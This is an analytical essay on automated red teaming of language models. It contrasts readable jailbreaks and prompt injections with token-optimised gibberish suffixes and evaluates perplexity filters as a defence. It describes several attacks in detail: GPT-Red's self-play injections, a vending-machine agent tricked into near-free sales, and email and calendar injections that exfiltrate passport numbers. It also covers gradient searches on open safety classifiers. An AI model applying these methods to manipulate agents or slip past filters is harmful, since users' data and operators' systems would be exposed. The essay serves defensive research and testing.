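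GPT-Red was trained through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender learn by competing with each other. In a typical round, the defender is working on an ordinary task, such as searching the web, and GPT-Red has a goal, such as getting the defender to leak private data. GPT-Red is allowed to change one thing that the defender will read, such as a search result. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender and revises it based on the response. If the final version passes automated checks for rule violations, the defender resumes its task with the attack in place. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. As the defender improves, GPT-Red's old attacks stop working and it has to find new ones.

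In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, much as Perez and colleagues' question writer had settled on questions about invisibility. Training against many defenders with different weaknesses reduced this problem. The full training run used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

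OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a post announcing the system, reports the main results. In a replica of a public prompt-injection contest, GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. It also attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

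OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. One type of attack imitates the defender's own reasoning, so that the defender mistakes the attacker's instructions for its own conclusions. It worked on GPT-5.1 up to 95% of the time or more, but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time. When GPT-Red poses as a user and tries to override a developer's instructions, which OpenAI calls a direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol fails only 0.05% of the time. This is a large improvement against a strong attacker, but the 0.05% was measured on GPT-Red's attacks, so it covers only the kinds of attack GPT-Red writes.

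For jailbreaks, the rules steer GPT-Red away from unintelligible prompts. Wallace and colleagues reject any attack that does "not resemble plausible user conversations". They would presumably reject a request followed by a line of word fragments and stray brackets, so GPT-Red would get no reward for finding it.

The rules for prompt injection are looser. Wallace and colleagues only sometimes add further checks, such as on an attack's length or whether it matches the format of the material it replaces. GPT-Red can write and run code that generates variants of an attack, and it often has access to the probabilities of the defender's output tokens. A gradient-free token search uses both, so GPT-Red could in principle discover a token-optimised attack. But it has a limited number of queries, and it started out as GPT-5.5, a model that had learned to write fluently. The injections that Wallace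 and colleagues print, which include fake system rules and fake maintenance notices, are all readable.

The paper doesn't test GPT-5.6 with any token-optimised attacks. Its attacks come from GPT-Red, other attacker models and people, including players of an online game about prompt injection. The closest to unintelligible are the "edge case" prompts, which use unusual formatting, several languages or special characters. In one, the developer has banned Unicode symbols and the user asks, in Chinese, for a reply in Chinese. The prompt exploits an ambiguity in the rule, but anyone who reads Chinese can understand it.

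Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe suffix searches as "distinct and complementary" to their own approach, and note that these searches often need white-box access, take many queries and transfer poorly to new models. Those are good reasons not to build GPT-Red around such a search, but weaker reasons for a developer to skip it altogether, because a developer has its own model's weights and can query the model as often as its budget allows. Perez and colleagues made this point in 2022, calling white-box methods "disproportionately useful to internal red teams" and encouraging others to develop them.

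### Diversity measured by meaning

Researchers have tried to make automated red teaming more varied, but they usually measure variety by the prompts' meaning or tactics, and adding a meaningless suffix barely changes either measure.

To avoid relying on fixed lists of harmful requests, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, gave a language model descriptions of many different people and had it write harmful prompts from each person's point of view. They kept the prompts that a separate model rated as most likely to succeed and sent the rest back for revision. In the harder of their two test sets, 82% of prompts drew harmful replies from GPT-4o and 44% did from Claude 3.5. Four sets of human-written prompts had success rates below 8% on all eight models in the study, although nobody had filtered those prompts for success in the same way.

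Diao and colleagues compared coverage by plotting prompts on a map that puts similar meanings close together. GCG's attacks landed largely on top of the requests they had started from, and the researchers took this as a sign of limited diversity. The attacks do lack diversity of topic, because a suffix doesn't change what the user is asking for. But a thousand different suffixes attached to one request would land in nearly the same place on such a map, even if each exploited the model in a different way.

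Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, broadened the range of goals instead. They took goals, such as generating malware, from garak, an open-source tool that scans models for weaknesses. They left out its attack prompts because they wanted a red-teaming model that could work from a plain description of any new goal. A larger model supplied specific examples of each goal and ways to disguise a request. The approach improved attacks even on goals the red-teaming model was not trained on. It covers more of what an attacker might want, but the attacks still come from a language model following instructions in ordinary language.

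In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to vary the tactics as well. They noticed that a trained attacker tends to rely on a few tricks, and compared this to a gradient search that keeps finding similar suffixes. They therefore rewarded their attacker more for attacks that differed in style from its previous ones. They also rewarded it more for staying close to a plain-language example, which discourages gibberish in the same way as Perez and colleagues' penalty.

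Other programmes add attempts or topics. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic has tested models with campaigns of 200 attempts, in which an attacker model learns from each failure. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, with four families of automated attack. Adding attempts and topics tests the included kinds of attack more thoroughly, but how well a test covers unintelligible prompts depends on how many of those kinds search over tokens.

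### Reasons for preferring readable prompts

The most common reason for designing these methods around readable prompts is realism. Beutel and colleagues describe suffix attacks as "unlikely to be requests from real users even adversarial ones". OpenAI likewise emphasised "realistic" attacks when it described an earlier automated attacker for its Atlas browser, and argued that reinforcement learning resembles the way human attackers adapt. This reasoning is convincing for harm that arises in ordinary use, since nobody types a GCG suffix by accident, while anybody might ask a chatbot what it would do if it were invisible. It is less convincing for deliberate misuse, because an attacker can run a search or copy a published string. Beutel and colleagues also consider suffix attacks useful for finding the limits of a model's robustness.

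Readable failures are also easier to diagnose. Perez and colleagues clustered the questions that had drawn offensive replies and saw that the chatbot tended to go along with offensive premises. They traced one offensive joke to the training data, where it appeared 546 times, and a developer could delete it before training the next model. They also found problems that people had overlooked. Of the 100 phrases most strongly associated with offensive replies, 37 never appeared in a set of conversations where people had tried to provoke chatbots.

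A suffix like "Tues ]; ovich" gives no such clues about which topic or training document is to blame. Such suffixes can still help researchers find weak points inside a model, as they did for Ben-Tov and colleagues, but this takes white-box access and a lot of work, whereas anyone can read a list of questions.

The third reason is that OpenAI wanted attacks it could use to train its models. Training on realistic attacks should make a model better at resisting the attacks it is most likely to meet, but it may or may not help against token-optimised strings.

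Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, go further and argue that automated red teaming neglects likely prompts. They say it has concentrated on success rates and so tends to produce prompts with high perplexity. They consider low-perplexity prompts more important because these are harder to filter, more likely to come up in innocent use and more useful as examples of what a model should avoid. They trained an attacker model to continue ordinary Reddit conversations in ways that led another model to produce unsafe text. The attacker's reward included the average log probability of its own words, with an adjustable weight, to penalize unlikely text. On one Llama model, it succeeded about five times as often as earlier methods, using prompts about twice as likely to occur.

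Hardy and colleagues are criticising academic attack methods, many of which ignore fluency. Their criticism is compatible with the view that unintelligible prompts are neglected, because that view concerns tests that rely on people or fluent models, including GPT-Red. Hardy and colleagues also studied models continuing a text rather than deciding whether to refuse a request, so their results don't show which prompts best overcome refusal training. They accept that searches without a fluency requirement may be useful for finding a model's worst-case failures.

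### Tests that include optimised strings

Kumar and colleagues argue that developers overlook gibberish suffixes partly because people can't write them by hand. They write that "little attention is given to gibberish input spaces", referring to safety training as much as testing. They intend their suffix generator as a red-teaming tool to help with both.

Even a test that includes GCG can have a gap, because testers nearly always put the optimised tokens after the request. In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) tried them both before and after it, using 100 harmful requests and five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Neither position was better on every model. When they ran the search on the target model itself, tokens optimised for the front worked for 60% of requests on a Qwen model, compared with 45% for tokens optimised for the end. On a Mistral model,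 the figures were 71% and 94%.

Moving a finished string could also make a large difference. Suffixes found using Llama-2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests when they stayed at the end, and for 73% when success in either position counted. Some of this gain may come from having a second try. Still, Eddoubi and colleagues have good reason to call the fixed position a "critical blind spot". They are criticising token-optimised tests that are too narrow, not the tests without any optimised strings that the coverage argument is about.

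Some published test programmes do use optimised strings. Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini include an attack that adds random tokens to an injected instruction and keeps those that make it more likely to work. The garak scanner also has a GCG test, with public results for some recent models. AVID (2026), a database of AI vulnerabilities, records that Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, passed all 26 trials, and another AVID record gives the same score for gemma-3n, a small model from Google.

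These scores are better evidence about unintelligible prompts than any number of readable tests, but they are still weak. Even if the 26 trials were independent draws from all GCG suffixes, a perfect score would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 11%. The test's name, "GCGCached", also suggests that it replays stored suffixes rather than searching for new ones. If so, a pass shows that strings found earlier, probably on other models, don't transfer to this one. A developer could also pass by blocking the stored strings.

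*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that many of the attacks in automated tests are "strong but narrow", and that a better score may mean only that a developer has fitted its model to a known set of them. To find out whether a new search would succeed, a developer has to run one against its own model, trying the adversarial tokens in more than one position.

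## Does the gap matter if attackers can use plain language?

The gap matters most for AI agents that read text from strangers, and for models and filters that anyone can download. It matters less for a closed chatbot, because people who attack it through a chat window can usually do at least as well with plain language.

Many researchers doubt that unintelligible prompts deserve much attention, because attackers tend to use whatever works with the least effort. If readable attacks are easier to produce, need no gradients, transfer better between models and succeed more often, then a tester who covers them has covered nearly everything that real attackers do.

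### Microsoft's experience

Microsoft's AI red team tested more than 100 products and reports in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) that "basic" techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Gradient-based attacks take a lot of computing power and typically need full access to the model, which most commercial systems don't give. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate much more widely on online forums than adversarial suffixes do.

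The team attacks whole products, which have weaknesses that a token search on the model alone would miss. In one operation, the testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They first used a language with little training data to find out which internal functions a system had. They then planted an instruction that made the system write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract users' private data. In another operation, a model that accepts images usually refused harmful requests typed as text, but often complied when the testers laid the same instructions over a picture.

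Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled an automated phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo.

This testimony comes from experienced testers, but it includes no success rates. A team that prefers simple techniques will also learn more about how well those work than about the alternatives. Forums show what people are willing to share, which may differ from what a criminal group keeps to itself.

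### Readable attacks and GCG on the same models

In *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed attacks on undefended models, then used them on models protected by a filter that checked both the prompt and the reply. They counted an attempt as successful if it got past the filter and another model judged that the reply helped the attacker.

They compared five attacks. In PAIR, a language model keeps rewriting a request in response to the target's replies. Their own method probes the target to find out which kind of disguise it handles worst, such as a metaphor or a role-play, and then disguises the request that way. They also tried GCG, handwritten jailbreaks from a public collection, and a hybrid that adds tokens found by random search to a handwritten template.

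| Attack | Llama-2 | Vicuna | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised requests | 25% | 21% | 45% | 52% |
| PAIR | 3% | 22% | 23% | 31% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 1% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 8% | 15% | 20% | 5% |
| Hybrid | 19% | 13% | 15% | 20% |

On GPT-4, the strongest of these models, PAIR succeeded six times as often as GCG, and the disguised requests ten times as often. This supports the objection, although Wu and colleagues designed the disguised requests themselves. The other results in the table support it less. GCG beat PAIR on Llama-2, and the hybrid, which relies partly on a token search, beat every readable attack there except the disguised requests. The ready-made jailbreaks hardly worked, so being readable doesn't make an attack effective. All four models are also several years old.

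### People against an automated attacker

A comparison of human and automated attackers also supports the objection. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

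This work included a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each challenge, an AI agent carried out a task for a user, and participants wrote text that the agent would come across, trying to divert it to a task of the attacker's choosing. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, revise the text and try again. The automated attacker faced many of the same challenges. It was a language model that proposed injections, received feedback on how well they had worked and revised the more promising ones, with up to 800 queries per scenario.

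In the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated attacker attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the automated attacker succeeded in 69%. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against a single run of the program. Most submissions failed. For example, against a defence called MELON, at most 2.4% worked on any one model. Nasr and colleagues expect the program to do much better with several runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

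Comparing the program with individuals is fairer. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the program, and the program beat the other two.

The automated attacker also wrote mostly readable text, so none of this shows that readable attacks are better than unreadable ones. Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against only one of the 12 defences, a protective prompt called RPO. It succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for a readable attack that a model had learned to write through reinforcement learning. They generally recommend other methods because they consider gradient-based attacks "still unreliable". Another reason is that GCG takes about 256,000 queries to optimise a 20-token suffix, while the automated attacker typically needed between 13 and 110 queries when it succeeded, depending on the model and defence.

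### How hard it is to cover readable attacks

Covering readable attacks is harder than the objection assumes, as Nasr and colleagues' results show. A fixed, readable template from a standard set of injection tests never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, while the automated attacker succeeded in 75% of scenarios. A tester who relied on the template would have missed all of these failures, which an attacker could have caused by writing in plain language.

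Wu and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect this. In their model, a defender has a limited budget for guarding against different disguises, and the attacker picks the disguise with the weakest guard. If guarding against one disguise gives no protection against any other, the attacker's best achievable success rate is:

J = 1 − (c / n) · p

Here c is the defender's budget, n is the number of possible disguises and p is the share of attacks that seek the most common harmful goal. Suppose there is only one goal, so p is 1, and the defender can fully guard against ten disguises. J is 0 if only those ten exist, but it rises to 78% if the attacker can combine any two of them, which gives 45 pairs.

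Real models carry over some of what they learn about one disguise to others, so the formula overstates the risk. When Wu and colleagues combined two disguises, the success rate on GPT-3.5 rose only from 45% to 50%. Still, a tester can't try every disguise, so a model can pass with some readable attacks untested, as well as the unreadable ones.

### Gemini and the stolen passport number

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini has a more direct test, because Shi and colleagues used both readable and partly unreadable attacks on the same tasks. They gave the model private information and tried to steal that information by prompt injection.

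In the email scenario, the user asks for a summary of the latest email, which contains the attacker's instruction to forward a private detail from the user's conversation with the assistant. In the calendar scenario, the attacker shares an event with the user. The event contains injected text meant to make the assistant copy the private detail into the event's description when the user asks for a summary.

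The private detail was a passport number, a US social security number or a password reset token. The injected text reached the model as plain text or in JSON, a structured data format. Two scenarios, three kinds of detail and two formats made 12 combinations.

The attacker didn't know the private detail or what the user had been discussing, so Shi and colleagues created 2,000 artificial conversations for each combination. They developed the injections on some of these and tested the best injection from each attack on 500 others. An injection succeeded only if the assistant called the right function with the right information. The success rate shows how well one fixed text would work on many users.

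They used three main attacks:

- **Actor Critic** has one language model write an injection. The target reveals how probable the desired action is, and a second model uses this to suggest improvements.
- **TAP**, short for Tree of Attacks with Pruning, tries many rewrites and drops the least promising. Shi and colleagues scored each rewrite by how closely the target's reply matched the desired function call, so TAP needed only the replies.
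- **Beam Search** starts with a readable instruction and adds random tokens to the end. It keeps the tokens that make the desired action more probable, so the result is an instruction followed by a line of unrelated word fragments and numbers.

Shi and colleagues tried GCG in preliminary tests but dropped it because Beam Search more efficiently found injections that worked across conversations. Both methods search over tokens, so their choice is not evidence that readable text works better.

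The target was a version of Gemini 2.0 with no defences against prompt injection. The table averages the results over the 12 combinations.

| Attack | Average success | Lowest | Highest | Average queries to find the best injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 87.5% | 12.4% | 100% | 3,300 |
| Actor Critic | 54.8% | 12.0% | 99.4% | 8,300 |
| Beam Search | 71.4% | 10.0% | 98.6% | 57,400 |

TAP, a readable attack, was the best overall. It beat Beam Search in 11 of the 12 combinations, using about a seventeenth as many queries and no access to probabilities. But Beam Search beat Actor Critic, the other readable attack, in 10 of the 12. Few attackers would choose an attack by its query count, since a highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

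Using several kinds of attack gave a better picture than using the best one alone. When the attacker wanted a password reset token by email and the injected text was in JSON, TAP succeeded 12.4% of the time, compared with 64% for Actor Critic and 86.4% for Beam Search. A tester who used only TAP would have thought the assistant fairly safe there. But for reset tokens in the JSON version of the calendar scenario, TAP succeeded 99.6% of the time and Beam Search only 10%.

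Beam Search is only a partial test of unreadable text. In the example Shi and colleagues print, the readable part consists of elaborate orders, which may explain some of the attack's success. Anyone who opened the email could also see what the attacker wanted.

After Google trained Gemini 2.5 to resist injections, readable attacks still worked much better than unreadable ones. When the target was a passport number, TAP succeeded 53.6% of the time in the email scenario and 94.6% in the calendar scenario, while Beam Search succeeded 4.2% and 0% of the time. An attacker would have a strong reason to prefer readable text. This counts against the argument that the gap matters because attackers will switch to unreadable strings once developers have defended against readable ones. But Google's training data drew on all three attacks, so a developer who trains only on readable attacks may get a different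 result.

### Text that only a machine reads

In a prompt injection, software reads the attacker's text on the user's behalf. The user may never look at the text, so it doesn't have to persuade a person or even look normal. Unreadability is therefore less of a handicap for the attacker than it would be in a phishing email, which a person has to believe.

Researchers have built injections of this kind. Shi and colleagues list *Imprompter*, a 2024 paper by Fu and colleagues about tricking AI agents into misusing their tools, among attacks whose text people can't interpret but which make a model do what the attacker wants.

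Unreadable text may even help the attacker. If a user or a security team finds an email with instructions for an assistant to forward passport numbers, they know what has happened and can search for similar messages. They can't tell from a string of word fragments what the attacker wanted, or even that an attack has taken place.

This advantage is limited, because attackers can also hide a readable instruction by putting it in white text on a white background or making it look like routine business. One of Nasr and colleagues' successful injections was a note claiming that company policy required the assistant to delete a certain file whenever it moved a meeting. A reader might well accept that note but would find a line of gibberish odd. Prompt injection removes a disadvantage of unreadable text, but it doesn't make unreadable text the obvious choice.

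### Attacks without the model's gradients

Most closed services don't reveal gradients, but some attacks don't need them. Beam Search needed only the probabilities of output tokens. If a service hides those too, an attacker may find a substitute. Shi and colleagues cite Labunets and colleagues (2025), who computed prompt injections against closed models by misusing a fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a copy of the model on their own examples. Such a service often reports a loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigns to those examples, and an attacker can use a number like this to score candidate strings. A provider can hide the loss or report it less precisely, but honest customers use it to check that their training is working.

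Some products also contain parts that an attacker can download. A company may protect a closed model with an open-weight safety classifier, which screens requests before they reach the model. The attacker can run a gradient search on a private copy of the classifier without sending the company any queries. In *Claudini*, attack methods designed by AI agents got as many as 80% of a set of dangerous requests past an open safety classifier in 2026, compared with under 50% for earlier methods. They also succeeded in every test against Meta-SecAlign, an open model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with 82% for the best earlier method.

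A jailbreak has to get past the classifier and also keep the model behind it from refusing. Readable attacks can do this too. Nasr and colleagues' automated attacker succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of four injection detectors placed in front of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 71% of the time against the fourth. It also succeeded against Meta-SecAlign 96% of the time, though on different tasks from those in *Claudini*.

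These results show that open components are vulnerable to both kinds of attack. They also weaken the argument from cost, because an attacker with a copy of the classifier pays only for computing time, doesn't risk an account ban and can keep searching until something works. If AI agents can improve the method, it also takes less expertise than it used to.

### Transfer to closed models

An attacker with no access to the target model's weights, its probabilities or any substitute for them has to find a string that works on another model and hope it transfers. The evidence on how often this works is mixed, and much of it is about models that developers have since replaced.

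After GCG's early success on commercial chatbots in July 2023, newer models were more resistant. In October 2024, the suffix-writing model that Kumar and colleagues trained still succeeded on 96% of requests to GPT-3.5, but on only 12% of requests to GPT-4, or 22% when an agreeing phrase followed the suffix.

Kumar and colleagues also compared gibberish with more natural text. With 200 tries per request on GPT-4o, their own gibberish succeeded on 18% of requests, while AdvPrompter, a rival system designed to produce fluent suffixes, succeeded on 4%. The difference is only seven requests out of 50, and the researchers noticed that AdvPrompter's suffixes could still look unnatural, but the result counts against the claim that readable attacks always transfer better.

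In May 2026, Wu and colleagues reported a success rate of 5% for GCG on GPT-4, compared with 31% for PAIR under the same conditions. The 5% isn't comparable with Kumar and colleagues' 12%, because they allowed 200 tries per request and added no filter.

Old injections can also fail on a new version of the same model. Shi and colleagues reported in May 2025 that a set of injections developed on Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model but only 18% on Gemini 2.5. New searches on Gemini 2.5 did much better, with TAP reaching 94.6%, so the failure of a reused attack is weak evidence that a new one would fail.

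Attacks may transfer more easily if models come to share weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues measured shared weaknesses in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026) by counting how many different suffixes it took to break every model in a group. They searched for a suffix that worked on as many models as possible, set aside the models it broke, and repeated the search on the rest.

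They started with open models, then trained them on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and, later, Claude Opus 4.6. Developers often use this technique, called distillation, to pass on a stronger model's abilities. The table gives the average number of suffixes needed per harmful request.

| Group | Before distillation | After DeepSeek-R1 | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
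| Eight models | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

After distillation, each suffix broke more models on average. Some of this may be because the training made individual models easier to break, and a model that answered the plain request counted as broken without any suffix. But this probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because in a group of ten smaller models, the number of suffixes needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, while the models' individual robustness fell by only 5.3%.

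The attackers in this experiment had access to all the models and optimised each suffix on several at once. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues didn't attack any closed models, so it is uncertain whether a suffix found on the distilled models would also work on Claude, which helped to train them. If it did, anyone who distilled a closed model would also have a good model for finding attacks on the original.

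### Where the objection holds

The objection is most convincing for a closed chatbot that reveals only its replies and has no downloadable safety filter. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from it can rephrase the request, read the reply and try again. A token search would have to run on a different model, and the result might not transfer. A tester with a small budget should start with readable attacks on such a system.

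The objection is weaker for an AI agent that reads email or web pages. Readable attacks did better on Gemini overall, but an attacker can try many texts automatically, needs only one that works on many users, and doesn't have to make it look natural. If the service also reveals probabilities, a token search requires few enough resources to try alongside a readable attack.

The objection that attackers can just use plain language is weakest for open-weight models and for products that depend on open-weight filters. Anyone can search in private for unintelligible prompts that work against these systems, then publish them for people who lack the skill to find their own. The objection also fails for well-funded attackers, whatever the system, because they can afford to try both kinds of attack and use whichever works.

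## How does a perplexity filter work, and what does it catch?

A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unpredictable a prompt is, and flags any prompt that scores above a threshold. It catches most token-optimised strings that were not designed to evade it, but almost no readable attacks. It also flags some ordinary prompts, especially code, mathematics, misspelt text and text in languages that the scoring model handles poorly.

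### Scoring a prompt

A scoring model computes the average negative log probability of the prompt's tokens, which is the logarithm of the perplexity. The prompt passes if this average is below a threshold. A threshold of 6.9 nats per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,000.

The scoring model can be the chatbot itself. This should add little computation because, as Shi and colleagues point out, a model already computes the probabilities when it processes the prompt. A developer can also use a separate, usually smaller model, such as GPT-2. *LatentBreak*, a 2025 study of jailbreaks, implements both kinds of filter and notes that some models react less strongly than others to an adversarial passage.

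A threshold that suits one scoring model may be useless for another. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) warns that perplexities from different language models aren't comparable. A developer who replaces the scoring model therefore has to set the threshold again.

### Averages and windows

Suppose a request contains 20 ordinary tokens that average 3.0 nats each, followed by a 20-token suffix that averages 10.3 nats, about what random tokens would score. The average for the whole prompt is:

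(20 × 3.0 + 20 × 10.3) / 40 = 6.65

That is a perplexity of about 770, so a filter with a threshold of 1,000 lets the prompt through, even though the suffix alone has a perplexity of nearly 30,000. The ordinary tokens lower the average. With 200 of them in front of the suffix, the perplexity of the whole prompt falls to 39.

A windowed filter avoids this by averaging over a few tokens at a time and flagging the prompt if any window exceeds the threshold. The table shows the example with a window of ten tokens.

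| Text scored | Average, in nats | Perplexity | Flagged at 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, with 20 ordinary tokens | 6.65 | 770 | No |
| Whole prompt, with 200 ordinary tokens | 3.66 | 39 | No |
| Window with 5 ordinary and 5 suffix tokens | 6.65 | 770 | No |
| Window with 4 ordinary and 6 suffix tokens | 7.38 | 1,600 | Yes |
| Window with 10 suffix tokens | 10.3 | 29,700 | Yes |

A window that slides one token at a time would catch any run of six or more such tokens, however long the rest of the prompt was. Some filters instead cut the text into separate chunks, which is quicker but can split a short string. If half of a ten-token string fell in one chunk and half in the next, both chunks would pass. A 20-token suffix, however, always fills at least one ten-token chunk.

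Shorter windows can catch shorter strings, but they also react more to single words. Suppose a rare surname scores 15 nats and the ordinary tokens around it score 3.0 each. In a ten-token window the average is 4.2 nats, a perplexity of 67. In a three-token window it is 7.0 nats, just over the threshold. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* proposes judging each token separately but taking its neighbours into account, so that one surprising word in a normal sentence is less suspicious than a run of them.

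### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless prompts that the filter flags. In *SoK*, a review of systems that screen for jailbreaks, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) treat this rate as one of the drawbacks of such systems, along with delay and extra memory use.

Jain and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. They measured the requests without suffixes, so that no request would trigger the filter on its own. For the windowed filter, they used the highest perplexity of any ten-token window in the same requests. These thresholds don't account for ordinary prompts, which vary much more in style than AdvBench's short English instructions.

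A developer can also choose an acceptable false positive rate and set the threshold to match. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used a ten-token sliding window to look for signs of manipulation in a model's replies, with a threshold that flagged at most 5% of the unmanipulated ones. With this method, the developer knows the false positive rate in advance, but only for text similar to the sample used to set the threshold.

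### The first tests

In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter on five open models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using each model to score its own prompts. In this test, they used GCG to generate 20-token suffixes without optimizing them to evade the filter. The whole-prompt filter let through 1% of the attacks on one model and none on the other four, and the windowed filter let none through on any model. Averaging over the whole prompt probably diluted the suffix's high perplexity only slightly because the harmful requests were short.

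They then ran the filters on ordinary instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection for comparing chatbots. The table shows how many the filters wrongly flagged.

| Scoring model | Whole prompt | Ten-token windows |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| Average | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The choice of scoring model mattered more than whether the filter scored whole prompts or windows. The windowed filter caught every attack with both Guanaco and ChatGLM, but it flagged more than six times as many ordinary instructions with Guanaco. Jain and colleagues call filtering on its own "heavy-handed" and say that dropping one harmless query in ten would be unacceptable for a service.

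Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tried to reduce false alarms by accounting for prompt length. They used GCG to generate 1,407 prompts from 67 harmful requests, and collected 79 handwritten jailbreaks and about 175,000 ordinary prompts. They then used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of every prompt. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts had a perplexity above 1,000, and all those that counted as attacks were above 200.

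The exceptions were prompts that still had GCG's starting suffix, a row of exclamation marks. These had perplexities below 18, because after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict. The researchers disregarded them because they didn't work as attacks, but these prompts show that meaningless text can have a very low perplexity.

Some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. Many of these prompts were very short, so the scoring model had little context and the filter had few tokens to average. Some one-word messages, such as "continue" and "thanks", had no perplexity, presumably because there was no earlier token to predict them from. A GCG prompt is longer because it contains a whole request and a suffix. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier, made up of many small decision trees, on each prompt's perplexity and length in tokens.

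They compared the classifier with simple thresholds using the F2 score, which combines precision (P, the share of flags that are right) with recall (R, the share of attacks caught) and gives more weight to recall:

F2 = 5PR / (4P + R)

| Method | F2, all attacks | F2, without handwritten jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% |
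| Perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% |

According to the paper's table, the classifier caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set, but according to its text, the classifier missed only handwritten jailbreaks. Either way, the F2 scores imply at most about 20 false alarms among some 26,000 ordinary prompts, a far lower rate than Jain and colleagues found. The conditions were favourable, however. The attacks for training and testing came from the same 67 requests, and all used GCG's default settings, so their lengths were similar. An attack of an unusual length might be harder to recognise.

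It caught none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks in the test set, whose perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text.

### Emails and real conversations

More recent tests have used other attacks and more realistic text. Shi and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on emails containing prompt injections aimed at Gemini 1.5, an earlier model than the one in their main experiments. They scored only the email, the part an attacker controls, and set the threshold so that the filter flagged at most 1% of harmless emails.

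| Attack | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught on Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | 75% | 68.75% |
| Actor Critic | 0% | 0% |
| TAP | 0% | 0% |

The filter caught most of the Beam Search attacks, which end in random tokens. It missed all of the readable attacks, including those from TAP, the most successful attack on Gemini 2.0.

The filter did better on Beam Search attacks that the researchers had developed on Gemma 2 and reused on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It caught 90% of these, with false alarms on 0.56% of harmless emails. Of the window sizes they compared, 20 tokens worked best, catching 81% of attacks with no false alarms and 90.5% with false alarms on 0.5% of emails. Shi and colleagues say the filter works extremely well on Beam Search. That is fair for such a simple check, but an attacker whose injections get through 10% to 30% of the time can send the same text to many people.

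The best comparison with real user queries comes from research on detecting stolen copies of models. A company that suspects someone of running a copy of its model can send a fingerprint, a secret query to which only that model gives a certain reply. Some fingerprinting methods use GCG to find the query. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines whether the person running the copy could use a perplexity filter to spot such queries and refuse to answer them.

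The researchers compared 128 GCG-based fingerprints with queries from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Perplexity scores from Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, separated the two groups almost perfectly. GPT-2's scores sometimes worked less well. A filter using them could block only about 90% of the fingerprints made for a Qwen model without refusing many ordinary queries.

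These fingerprints were entirely gibberish, so they were easier to detect than a suffix attached to a readable request. Another method put 32 optimised tokens before an ordinary question, which is closer to a jailbreak. The filter with Llama-3.2-1B blocked all of these too, with almost no effect on the model's benchmark scores. This is good evidence that a filter can distinguish plain GCG output from what people type, and that a modern scoring model helps.

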